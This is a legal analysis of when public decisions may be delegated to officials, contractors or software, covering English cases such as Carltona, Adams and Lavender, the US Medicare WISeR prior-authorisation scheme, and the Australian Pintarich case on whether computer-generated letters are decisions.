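Less serious powers are easier to delegate. In *Noon v Matthews* (2014), the Conservators of the River Cam had let their river manager prosecute people who ran punts unlawfully. Hutchings (2016), in *Delegation of Functions*, lists the factors that Lord Justice Beatson drew from earlier cases: whether the power is judicial or disciplinary, whether its use is final, whether Parliament chose the holder for personal qualifications, whether the holder heads a hierarchy, and whether delegation is inevitable. The Conservators met only four times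 a year, and a criminal court would make the final decision in each prosecution. Beatson held that the manager could decide whom to prosecute, but that the Conservators had to set the general policy.

### Why an official can decide for a minister

The largest exception comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company objected to the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant with the rank of assistant secretary had made the decision. Lord Greene, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, rejected the objection for two reasons. First, ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and government would stop if they had to. Second, ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do, including for giving a decision to somebody too junior.

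Under *Carltona*, the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. This is not strictly delegation, although lawyers often describe it that way, because a delegate exercises a power that somebody else has handed over, while the official receives no separate power. The Bar Council's *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, an essay on reforming the doctrine, explains that officials act as the minister's "alter ego", so the legal requirements for a valid delegation do not apply. The minister need not sign anything to authorise them, and a person cannot object to a decision because the minister never saw the file.

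Courts have extended the rule that officials may decide for a minister well beyond ministries. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) describes how judges applied it to the separate agencies that ministers set up to pay benefits and run motorways, reasoning that ministers still answered to Parliament for them. If a minister may use officials at all, a court will normally interfere with the choice of official only if it was irrational.

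But *Carltona* does not cover everyone who works for the state. In *R (Bourgass) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), prison rules required the Secretary of State's authority to keep a prisoner segregated for more than 72 hours. Governors and prison officers had been giving that authority themselves. The UK Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, because a governor holds an independent office with its own legal responsibilities and the rule existed so that somebody outside the prison would check what the prison was doing.

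Parliament can also exclude *Carltona* in plain words. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Secretary of State must "personally" take the decision to issue certain surveillance warrants. Cases are difficult when the statute is less clear.

### The detention of Gerry Adams

On 21 July 1973 a junior minister signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The order let the government detain him without trial. He twice tried to escape, and in 1975 courts convicted him of both attempts. Government papers released decades later showed that a senior barrister had advised in 1974 that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had to consider each order personally. Adams appealed, arguing that nobody could commit the crime of escaping from unlawful custody.

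In May 2020 all five UK Supreme Court judges agreed with Adams and quashed his convictions. The court's summary of the case, *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2020), sets out Lord Kerr's reasons. The legislation separated making an order, which it gave to the Secretary of State, from signing one, which junior ministers could also do. Lord Kerr saw no point in this if a junior minister could do both. He also considered detention without trial, potentially without limit, so "momentous" a power that Parliament must have meant the Secretary of State to use it personally, and he saw no evidence that this would have been an impossible burden.

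The wording is less conclusive than Lord Kerr thought. A clause that lets junior ministers sign detention orders could equally suggest that Parliament expected them to deal with the cases. *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020), published by the think tank Policy Exchange, attacks the court's treatment of the facts, pointing out that the judgment never identifies the minister who signed.

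Other critics worried about the effect on government. Lord Kerr had said, without needing to decide the point, that courts should not presume that *Carltona* applies, but should look at the legislation's framework and language and the importance of the subject. The barrister David Lock warned, in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, that officials might have to reconsider their assumption that they could act unless a statute clearly provided otherwise. The Bar Council essay asks how an official with an urgent case is supposed to know whether it is serious enough for the minister. It cites a judge who in 1976 rejected a test of seriousness because it would leave officials "groping in a perpetual twilight".

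These fears look exaggerated. Paul Daly took a calmer view in *Escape from Carltona?* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020), and Butler's reading of the judgment supports him. Butler points out that seriousness only reinforced a conclusion Lord Kerr had already reached from the wording. Lord Kerr also did not overrule an earlier decision that officials could extend a terrorism suspect's detention beyond 48 hours. Seriousness may decide the question when a statute is ambiguous, but it has not yet been enough by itself.

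Parliament responded only to the problem of internment and left Lord Kerr's general test in place. The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 retrospectively validated custody orders made by junior ministers and barred compensation for them. In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared those provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and in October 2025 the government introduced a bill with new clauses on the same orders.

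### Officials who filter the minister's cases

A minister may rely on officials to sort requests for the use of a power that only the minister can exercise. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered how far this sorting may go. The Migration Act allows the minister to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one if that is in the public interest. Only the minister may use this power, and the minister has no duty to consider any request. Two people's requests never reached the minister because officials following ministerial guidelines had decided that their circumstances were not "unique or exceptional".

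The court held that the officials had acted unlawfully. Daly explains in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* that the statute reserved to the minister both the decision to intervene and the decision *not* to intervene. By telling officials to close every case they thought unexceptional, the minister had handed them the judgement about the public interest. Justice Steward dissented, calling the guidelines "a sensible administrative mechanism".

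None of the judges objected to sorting as such. Three of them said that the minister could have set objective criteria, and a rule against repeat requests would presumably qualify. A program that applied that rule would carry out a choice the minister had already made, but a model trained on old files to predict which cases are exceptional would do what the Australian officials did, and the minister would still not have decided.

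### Advice and rubber stamps

Sometimes the official named in a statute signs a decision but leaves the judgment to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted permission to extract minerals from farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected, and he refused the company on that basis. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because it was "not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible". The housing minister had not formally delegated the decision and was free to ask for his colleague's opinion, but he was wrong to treat an objection as decisive.

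Other cases suggest that an official who takes advice must be free to reject it. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council could not ban every film that the British Board of Film Censors had not passed, because that made the censors' decision final. In the *Blackburn* case of 1976, the Greater London Council's rules let it ban a film that the censors had passed. It had never done so, but the Court of Appeal held that keeping the power was enough.

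The official must also know enough to disagree. In a 2011 case about taxis in Stratford-upon-Avon, a council committee had debated whether every new cab should take wheelchairs, but the cabinet that adopted the policy had received too little information to form its own view. The Court of Appeal held that the cabinet's decision was flawed because its members needed to know "the main lines of relevant debate", though not every detail.

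Finally, the official has to consider the merits. In 2005 a judge quashed a Leicestershire traffic order because there was no evidence that the lawyers who approved it had thought about anything except the drafting.

These requirements are not demanding, especially when the adviser is an expert. In *Audit Commission v Ealing* (2005), the commission automatically rated a council "weak" if the social care inspectorate had given it no stars. The first judge thought this was very like *Lavender*, and it does look that way. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the inspectorate's scoring was transparent and objective, and the commission had in effect adopted it as its own. The case is the most helpful authority for a public body that wants to rely on a score, but a body can hardly adopt a weighting system that nobody can describe to it.

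### Where software fits

One answer is that software is only an instrument, and an official who uses it has delegated nothing. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, summarises the case that two American scholars, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, made for this view:

1. Software has no interests of its own and pursues the objective that officials give it.
2. Officials keep ultimate control over its specification.
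3. It works like a measuring instrument, and the law has long let officials rely on those.

Oxford Law Blogs (2017) concludes that machine learning is "just like any other machine". Casale replies that a trained model may rely on correlations that no official chose, and that the officials who use it cannot follow its reasoning. She adds that such a model can keep changing after deployment. Some do, but developers often freeze a model before releasing it, so the better objection is that nobody in the public body decided how the model should weigh one fact against another.

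The comparison with measurement also fails for many decisions about people. A breath-testing device measures the alcohol in a driver's breath, which is there whether or not anyone has to make a decision. But a finding that Ms Pike, the woman whose council cut her home care, needs 18 hours of help depends on a judgement about how much help is enough, and for what sort of life. The instrument view suits a formula for a pension rate much better than it suits her assessment.

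A second view treats software that decides cases as a delegate, or near enough to one that a public body needs statutory authority to use it:

1. Parliament gave the decision in each case to a named person or body.
2. If software produces the result and no authorised person considers the case, the named decider has not decided it.
3. The existing exceptions rest on assumptions about human officials, and legislators were seldom thinking of software when they wrote the Acts.
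4. A public body therefore needs a new statutory power before it can leave such decisions to software.

Sales comes close to this. He told the government's lawyers that they could not assume that *Carltona* extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to "delegate" to a machine. In his view, a body considering such a system should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions that way. He thought legal power might not be a significant issue where a person takes an active part in each case. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, starts from a similar assumption, that public law attributes the use of statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility.

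Defenders of automation can attack the second premise. A council that chooses a system, tests it and sets what it counts has arguably decided all the cases in advance, as the Audit Commission did. The Australian case of *Pintarich* drew attention to a separate dispute about whether a result that no person considered is a "decision" at all. Software cannot be a delegate, because it is not a legal person and cannot hold a power, but this does not help the public body. In *Lavender* it was enough that the housing minister had not decided, and nobody asked whether the Minister of Agriculture was a delegate. A minister who leaves cases to a program may not have decided them either.

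Casale proposes adapting *Carltona*. The doctrine suits software in one respect, because the minister stays responsible for whatever an official does and could stay responsible for a program in the same way. Casale would also apply to software the limits judges have placed on the use of officials. *Adams* would keep the gravest decisions away from software. Just as an official must be senior enough for the task, a program would have to be technically good enough for it. *Bourgass* would require an unbroken line of accountability from the program to the minister, which a private developer's involvement could break. A judge could apply all these tests without understanding how the program reached its result.

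The Bar Council essay would also require explainability. It doubts that a minister could lawfully use AI in this way without first being satisfied that its decisions were "rationally explicable and demonstrably fair and unbiased". It also recommends settling the matter by statute, because *Carltona* alone would not be adequate.

Lord Greene's two reasons give this proposal only partial support. Necessity may justify automating millions of tax calculations, but it is a weak argument for a council whose officers assessed home care themselves last year, because the council could carry on without automation, even if automation saved money. On answerability, a minister can ask an official what happened and why, and can move the official to other work. The explainability requirement is meant to replace some of that control. But the essay and Casale propose what the law should become, and no judge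 has to follow them.

Butler doubts that the doctrine would be adequate even with adjustments, because judges look at who took the final decision and pay little attention to what shaped it. A private testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests for student visas. By Butler's account, its algorithm flagged 97 per cent of 58,000 results as fraudulent, and the Home Office relied on those findings to withdraw thousands of visas. The doctrine would have given those students little help, since the Home Office took the final decision to withdraw each visa. Yet a court applying it could find a fully automated system unlawful even if senior officials had carefully designed every part of it.

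Butler finds an approach based on *Noon v Matthews* more promising. In that case, the Conservators had to set the policy on punts, but their manager could choose whom to prosecute. Similarly, the law could require a senior official to make the important design choices, such as which errors are worse, and let the system produce the individual results. Butler accepts that this would be a large step for judges and that legislation might be necessary.

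In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police had used facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential, and officers looked at each match before acting on it. The Court of Appeal held that neither fact excused this failure. The police had their own "non-delegable" duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider discrimination, and they could not leave it to the manufacturer. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams concludes from the case that public bodies must take responsibility for genuine policy choices inside the software they buy, even if that means getting involved before the purchase.

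Under present law, the second view is the safest guide when software produces the final decision and the statute calls for judgement. The instrument view is adequate for measurement and arithmetic. Most systems, however, recommend a result that a person then approves, and for these the rubber-stamp cases matter more than any theory of what software is.

### Whether anyone decided Ms Pike's case

The Care Act 2014 gives the decision about Ms Pike's care to the council, not to a named officer. *Carltona* concerns ministers, so the council has to rely on statutory powers to delegate. The Local Government Act 1972 lets it act through a committee or an officer. The Care Act also lets it authorise an outside "person" to carry out many of its care functions, and treats what that person does as the council's own act. That person can be a private firm but not the firm's software, which is not a person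 in law. If the council had simply sent out the system's figure, Ms Pike would have a good argument that nobody with authority had made the decision.

However, the council will say that an officer made the decision by clicking "approve". Councils have used similar systems for years to turn a disabled person's needs into a budget. Williams notes that the courts upheld them in *Savva* (2010) and *KM* (2012), largely because the result was "only a starting point". If Ms Pike's officer treated 18 hours as the answer, the council has lost that defence.

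The officer had visited Ms Pike and knew enough to disagree with the figure. If the council had forbidden officers to change it, the case would be close to *Lavender*, and Ms Pike should win. She should also win if the officer could have changed it but never considered whether 18 hours was enough, although this would be harder to prove. The council would cite *Blackburn*, where an unused power was sufficient. In reply, she would cite the Leicestershire lawyers, who had authority to consider the merits but did not do so. Sales's conditions favour her, because he would expect the council to show meaningful oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change the result.

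*Ealing* would help the council if the software used a published table of points that the council had examined and approved, but much less if it used a trained model that neither the officer nor the council could explain.

Even then she might not get the decision quashed. Hutchings says that complaints about delegation often fail at this last stage because the judge thinks a proper decision would have been the same. A London nightclub lost that way in 2011, when the Court of Appeal called its point an "arid technicality". Legislation now generally requires judges to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. The council would therefore have to persuade the judge that an officer who had considered Ms Pike's needs would very probably have cut the same twelve hours, and it could not do that just by running the program again.

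## Public decisions that may not be contracted out in the United States

English judges start from the person or body that Parliament named. American law also sets four separate limits on handing government decisions to private firms. The Constitution restricts the transfer of government power to private bodies, and federal policy reserves some work for federal employees. Individual benefit programmes have their own staffing rules, and certain constitutional duties stay with the government whoever does the work.

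A program that began in January 2026 raises all four. Original Medicare, the government-run form of the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private firms in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now use AI to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose the procedures partly because of evidence of fraud or poor value. It plans to run the program until the end of 2031.

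### Who refuses treatment under WISeR

A doctor can ask the firm for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the firm review the bill before Medicare pays. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), software may approve a request by itself, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The firm supplies the clinician. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* also states that a refusal "cannot be performed solely by technology". Several states impose a similar rule on private insurers.

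After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But an appeal is available only after she has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. No appeal is therefore possible if the doctor will not risk going unpaid and the patient cannot promise to pay the bill herself.

The firms earn a percentage of what Medicare saves. CMS counts the requests that did not lead to a paid claim and multiplies them by the average payment for such claims over the previous 12 months. It then deducts an amount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average payment is $5,000, Medicare used to refuse 3 per cent of these claims, and the firm's share is 10 per cent. Each refusal that lasts then earns the firm $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.10, or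 $485, while an approval earns it nothing.

CMS has tried to offset this incentive. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and takes the payment back if the refusal is overturned on appeal. It also cuts payments to firms with low quality scores, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A firm that lost 10 per cent could make up the difference with about 11 per cent more lasting refusals. CMS's power to withhold payments altogether or expel a firm is probably a better deterrent.

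The same records show that two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. That does not prove the refusals were wrong, since CMS had picked procedures it suspected doctors of overusing. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early figures from one state, where the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed requests first turned down. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, often exceed 90 per cent, but for a different mix of treatments.

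The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days, though the target was 72 hours. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous".

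CMS wrote to four of the six firms in the first three months about backlogs, missing letters and other failings. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 pages, including these letters, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. Two of the firms largely blamed a rushed start. Innovaccer, the Ohio firm, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that the firm would approve every request automatically until the software worked.

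### Private bodies with government power

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The producers were private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the other producers. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

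The most recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company projects the income and costs, and the FCC uses its figures to set the charge. Consumers' Research, a campaign group, complained that the FCC approved the projections almost automatically.

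Justice Kagan, writing for six of the nine judges, replied that this did not matter because the company's figures could not take effect without "an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret, since officials may have settled disagreements informally beforehand, or their own rules may have left the company little to decide.

On Kagan's reasoning, an American agency that accepted every recommendation from a contractor's software would not break this constitutional limit, as long as it kept the power to reject them. An English court would be stricter. In *Lavender*, the housing minister signed the refusal himself but still lost because he had treated a colleague's objection as decisive. Kagan's opinion concerned a charge on an industry, however, and a person who loses a benefit may have separate rights to a fair procedure.

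A federal appeals court was stricter in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Congress had told the FCC to decide when established telephone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors, and the FCC passed much of that decision to state regulators. The court accepted that officials can normally delegate a power to their subordinates, much as ministers can under *Carltona*. But they need affirmative evidence that Congress allowed them to delegate it outside the agency, even to another public body. The court reasoned that when outsiders decide, the public cannot tell whom to blame, and the outsiders may pursue their own aims. Agencies may still seek facts and advice from outsiders, but they may not rubber-stamp decisions the outsiders have made.

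The two rulings are compatible because *Consumers' Research* concerns what the Constitution permits, while *U.S. Telecom* concerns what Congress meant when it gave an agency a power. Congress can therefore authorise an arrangement that *U.S. Telecom* would otherwise forbid, but not one that *Carter Coal* forbids.

WISeR is hard to reconcile with Kagan's test. The private contractors that process Medicare claims must now refuse any claim for which a WISeR firm has refused approval, and no CMS official has to agree before a refusal takes effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concludes that the scheme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the firms.

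The government would answer that the firms apply published coverage rules, that CMS audits them, and that an appeal can eventually reach a judge in the health department and then a court. The coal producers wrote rules for their rivals, a greater power than applying existing rules to a patient's request. Private insurers have also decided Medicare claims since the 1960s. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let insurers appoint the officers who heard some disputes about those claims, partly because the insurers paid claims with government money and had no financial stake in the result. The WISeR firms do have a financial stake, which is probably the best constitutional argument against the scheme.

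An argument based on *U.S. Telecom* looks stronger on the merits, but courts may never hear it. The statute CMS relies on lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive some Medicare rules during the tests. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS's official notice of the scheme, waives parts of the rules that might "restrict what entity performs" the reviews. Removing a prohibition is not obviously the same as giving permission. However, the same statute bars courts from reviewing which schemes CMS tests, which firms take part and how it designs the test.

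Nobody appears to have won a ruling on these points. EFF's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, concerns access to records, not the scheme's legality. GAO decided only that CMS should have sent its notice to Congress before the scheme began. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the scheme. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Hanson reports that the temporary spending law under which WISeR continues expires on 11 December.

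### Work reserved for federal employees

Federal agencies may not contract out an "inherently governmental function". The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines this as a function so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The rule exists because people who commit the government to a course of action should answer to the government, and a contractor's staff answer to a company.

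A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office sets out two tests. Some functions qualify by their nature, because they exercise the sovereign power of the United States, as a criminal prosecution does. Others qualify because of the discretion they involve. Under this second test, a function is inherently governmental if the person performing it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing rules do two things:

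- identify a range of acceptable decisions
- subject the person's choice to final approval or regular oversight by officials.

The 1998 Act covers judgements that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons, and the policy letter's examples include hearings to decide whether someone may take part in a government programme. Contractors may still gather information and make recommendations. The letter also lets them exercise some discretion if an official sets the overall course and can override them.

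WISeR could pass or fail this test. Medicare's coverage rules limit what the firms may decide, CMS regularly audits their work, and Congress has expressly allowed contractors to decide Medicare claims. But in the ordinary process, no CMS official has a chance to override a refusal before it affects the patient. The firm's decision looks routine when the coverage rule for a procedure is precise, but it looks more like one a federal employee should make when the rule leaves the clinician to judge whether the patient has tried other treatments for long enough.

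Even if this argument is right, a patient could do little with it, because the policy letter disclaims any intention to create rights enforceable in court. The limit also does not stop an agency from automating its own work. If an agency built its own software and let it refuse claims, no federal employee would make the decision, but the agency would not have contracted anything out. The reason for the rule applies to that case more clearly than its wording does.

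### Benefits that only public staff may decide

Some benefit programmes have firmer rules. Medicaid, which federal and state governments fund jointly, provides health care for people on low incomes. Federal law requires each state to put one agency in charge of it, so that patients and the federal government know who is responsible.

In *K.C. v. Shipman* (2013), North Carolina had engaged a regional managed-care organisation to run services for people with developmental disabilities. Some of these people sued after the organisation reduced their services, and a judge ordered it to restore the services. The state agency did not pursue an appeal, but the organisation tried to appeal alone. The federal appeal court dismissed its case because a contractor that could continue the litigation without the agency would be overriding the body that the law had put in charge.

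The single-agency rule keeps final authority in one agency but does not require that agency's staff to do all the work. Private managed-care companies, for example, refuse treatment to Medicaid patients every day, subject to appeals. But federal regulations let the state agency delegate eligibility decisions only to another government body that hires staff on merit.

Food assistance and unemployment insurance have similar staffing rules. The federal food-assistance statute requires states to use merit-system employees to certify that households are eligible. Congress added a merit-staffing requirement for unemployment insurance in 1939, mainly to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters. In 1997 the federal government refused to let Texas use private companies' staff to decide who qualified for food stamps and Medicaid.

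Federal agencies have applied these rules to automation cautiously. In January 2024 the Department of Agriculture told states that they could automate routine tasks in food assistance, such as moving data between systems, but that the merit-staffing requirement still reserved eligibility decisions for public employees. The Department of Labor had earlier let states contract out clerical work on unemployment claims, but not decisions about entitlement. In 2015 it told them to verify any computer match suggesting that someone had been overpaid, instead of treating the match as proof.

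These rules suit software only in part, because a program has no party loyalty and cannot be hired as a political favor. But merit-system employees also have no share in the savings from a refusal, and the agency that must defend their decisions can question and retrain them. Those advantages disappear if a private vendor's program decides, and they shrink if the employee merely accepts the program's answer. The word "merit" does not settle whether the employee must do more than click to approve that answer.

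Medicare has no equivalent rule, so WISeR's clinicians can be private employees. A state that copied the scheme to decide who qualifies for food assistance would break federal law, however accurate its software was. A state could probably use private firms legally to review treatment for people already on Medicaid, provided that the state agency kept control of policy.

### Prison medicine and other constitutional duties

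Under the fourth limit, governments can contract out the work but remain bound by the duty. Quincy West, a prisoner in North Carolina, tore his Achilles tendon. Samuel Atkins, a private surgeon whom the state paid to hold clinics at a prison hospital, treated the injury with plaster casts. West alleged that Atkins refused to arrange surgery despite acknowledging that West needed it. A lower court held that West could not bring a constitutional claim against Atkins, because a doctor exercising professional judgement was not acting for the state.

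In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that contracting out prison medicine "does not relieve the State of its constitutional duty" to provide adequate treatment. West could not leave prison to find another surgeon, so the state had to provide one. Atkins, the surgeon it chose, was exercising the state's power regardless of the terms of his contract.

This is close to the reasoning in *Woodland*, where the pupil could not choose her swimming teacher, but the American claim is harder to win. A prisoner must prove deliberate indifference to a serious medical need, which is much worse than carelessness. The state or a prison health company is not automatically liable for its doctors' violations, so the prisoner usually has to sue the individual or show that the company's own policy caused the harm. If a prison used software to refuse operations, the duty would remain,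 but the prisoner would have to show that a person knew of the danger and ignored it, or that there was a policy of relying on the software despite known failures.

A Medicare patient is not in custody, so she can look for another doctor or pay for the injection herself if she has the money. The Constitution does not generally require the government to provide medical care to people who are free, so *West* gives her no right to the treatment. It does support the narrower point that a firm deciding on the government's behalf may have to respect constitutional limits on the government. In *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not acting for Pennsylvania when they withheld payment for disputed treatment of injured workers. But the Court suggested that the decisions of the private reviewers who resolved those disputes could count as the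 state's. The WISeR firms resemble the reviewers more than the insurers, since they decide whether public money will pay for someone's care.

### Whether an algorithm is a delegate at all

All four limits were developed to control people and companies. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that a properly specified algorithm does not itself create a delegation problem. When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". A machine-learning system needs much more exact instructions, because its designers must state mathematically what it should maximise or minimise. The software also has no business interests to protect, so the court's concern about self-interest in *Carter Coal* does not apply.

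Suppose a program estimates the probability, *p*, that a request fails Medicare's criteria, and officials instruct it to treat wrongly refusing a patient as *k* times as bad as wrongly paying for a procedure. To minimize expected harm, the program should recommend refusal only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad and 0.8 if a wrong refusal is four times as bad. The program would therefore recommend refusing a request with a *p* of 0.7 under the first instruction and approving it under the second.

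If CMS chooses *k*, Coglianese and Lehr have a strong case, because officials have made the policy and the program carries it out. If a WISeR firm chooses *k*, a company that profits from refusals has decided how much weight to give patients' interests, and the software's lack of self-interest does not protect against that. EFF reports that little is known about the systems the firms use, so outsiders cannot tell who chose *k*, or whether anyone chose it deliberately.

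Even an exact instruction can leave out what matters. A program trained to match past approvals has a clear mathematical goal, but those approvals may reflect which doctors kept better records. Caputo, who also draws on the intelligible-principle doctrine, thinks it could be reasonable to let an AI system work out risk thresholds for other AI systems if the system has clear enough guidance and follows set procedures. He adds that an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the threshold it proposes.

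Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Congress gives agencies power because their staff know the subject, can respond to new circumstances and can exercise judgement. If an agency buys a system that its staff cannot explain or adjust, it keeps the power but loses the expertise that justified it. Calo and Citron still want agencies to adopt tools that strengthen their abilities, and to be able to defend what those tools do.

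Coglianese and Lehr can reply that designing a good algorithm also takes expertise. An agency whose own doctors and statisticians build a system, choose its trade-offs and test it for errors may understand its decisions better than one that relies on thousands of hurried reviewers. This answers Calo and Citron when the agency builds the system itself, but it is much less convincing when the agency buys a finished product. In any case, Calo and Citron's objection is more a criticism of agencies' legitimacy than a rule a court could use to strike down a refusal.

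CMS wanted outside firms because they had experience of automated reviews that it lacked, and it hoped they would exceed Medicare's existing capacity. It had no such expertise to lose, but it still has to judge the firms' work, and its letters show that some failures are easier to see than others. CMS could count the 459 cases in New Jersey that were waiting for a decision letter, but with Virtix it could report only "denial patterns that raise questions". To answer those questions, it would need clinicians to read the refused requests and people who understood how the software had influenced the clinicians who signed the refusals.

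## Whether a computer's output is a decision in law

Rules about who may decide are of little use to someone if a court finds that nobody has decided anything. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that an official letter granting or refusing something may not record a decision, although people who receive one usually assume that it does.

### The letter that nobody read

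Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, took on the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". According to his own note of the call, Celantano wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

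Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer system produced a letter that went out without his reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included an estimated interest charge. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The bank lent Pintarich money based on the letter, and he paid on the due date. The tax office then demanded the rest of the interest, and in 2016 agreed to waive only part of it.

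Both sides accepted that if the office had already waived the interest in 2014, it had no power to decide the matter again. All three appeal judges thought that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, because Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much.

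The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, took this test from *Semunigus* (1999), in which a refugee tribunal member signed a ruling shortly before the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments. The dispute was about whether signing the ruling had made it final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so that court did not have to consider whether there can be a decision without any thought behind it. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue. In an earlier case, a Western Australian council gave one organiser a permit for a beach polo tournament, and the court held that in doing so it had also refused a rival who wanted the same beach on the same day.

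Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a correct letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned that version. Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He thought the usual account of a decision, as a human conclusion later put into words, might be becoming "an artefact of the past".

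The majority conceded that the result could seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. Kerr doubted this because officials increasingly rely on automated systems, and his doubt seems justified. His approach would not have bound the tax office to every misprint. Officials can sometimes treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect and decide again, but the tax office chose not to argue that it could do so here. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal (Huggins 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*), so the majority's test stands.

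### A refusal that nobody considered

Suppose a program refuses a woman's claim for a disability payment and sends her a letter. No official has seen the claim, and no statute authorises the program to decide it. On the majority's test, there has been no decision because there was no mental process. The main Australian statute on judicial review mostly concerns decisions, and the tribunal that can replace an agency's decision with a better one also needs a decision to review. The agency could therefore argue that she has nothing to challenge.

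She would still have a remedy. The same statute lets people complain that an agency has failed to make a decision, so a court could order the agency to consider her claim. But she would first have to discover that nobody had considered it, and she is unlikely to learn that from the letter. The order would also get her only the decision she should have had at the start, and if that was another refusal, she would have to begin her challenge again.

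Under Kerr's test, the refusal is a decision because the agency issued it in the ordinary course of its work and anyone would take it for one. She could ask the tribunal to replace it or a court to quash it, and could argue that nobody with authority had considered her claim. This approach is better because it separates whether an agency has made a decision from whether that decision is valid. Kerr did rely on an authorised officer having caused the letter to go out, which no officer does when a refusal is wholly automated. But he also wrote that decision-making can now "occur independently of human mental input".

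The majority's test does most harm when the computer's letter is favourable. A claimant whom a program has refused can at least insist that her claim is still open. When a program approves a claim, the agency can use the same argument to go back on the approval after the claimant has borrowed or spent money. (Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or a promise the office could not withdraw after he had relied on it. He raised these points too late for the court to consider them.)

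### Tax penalties that no officer imposed

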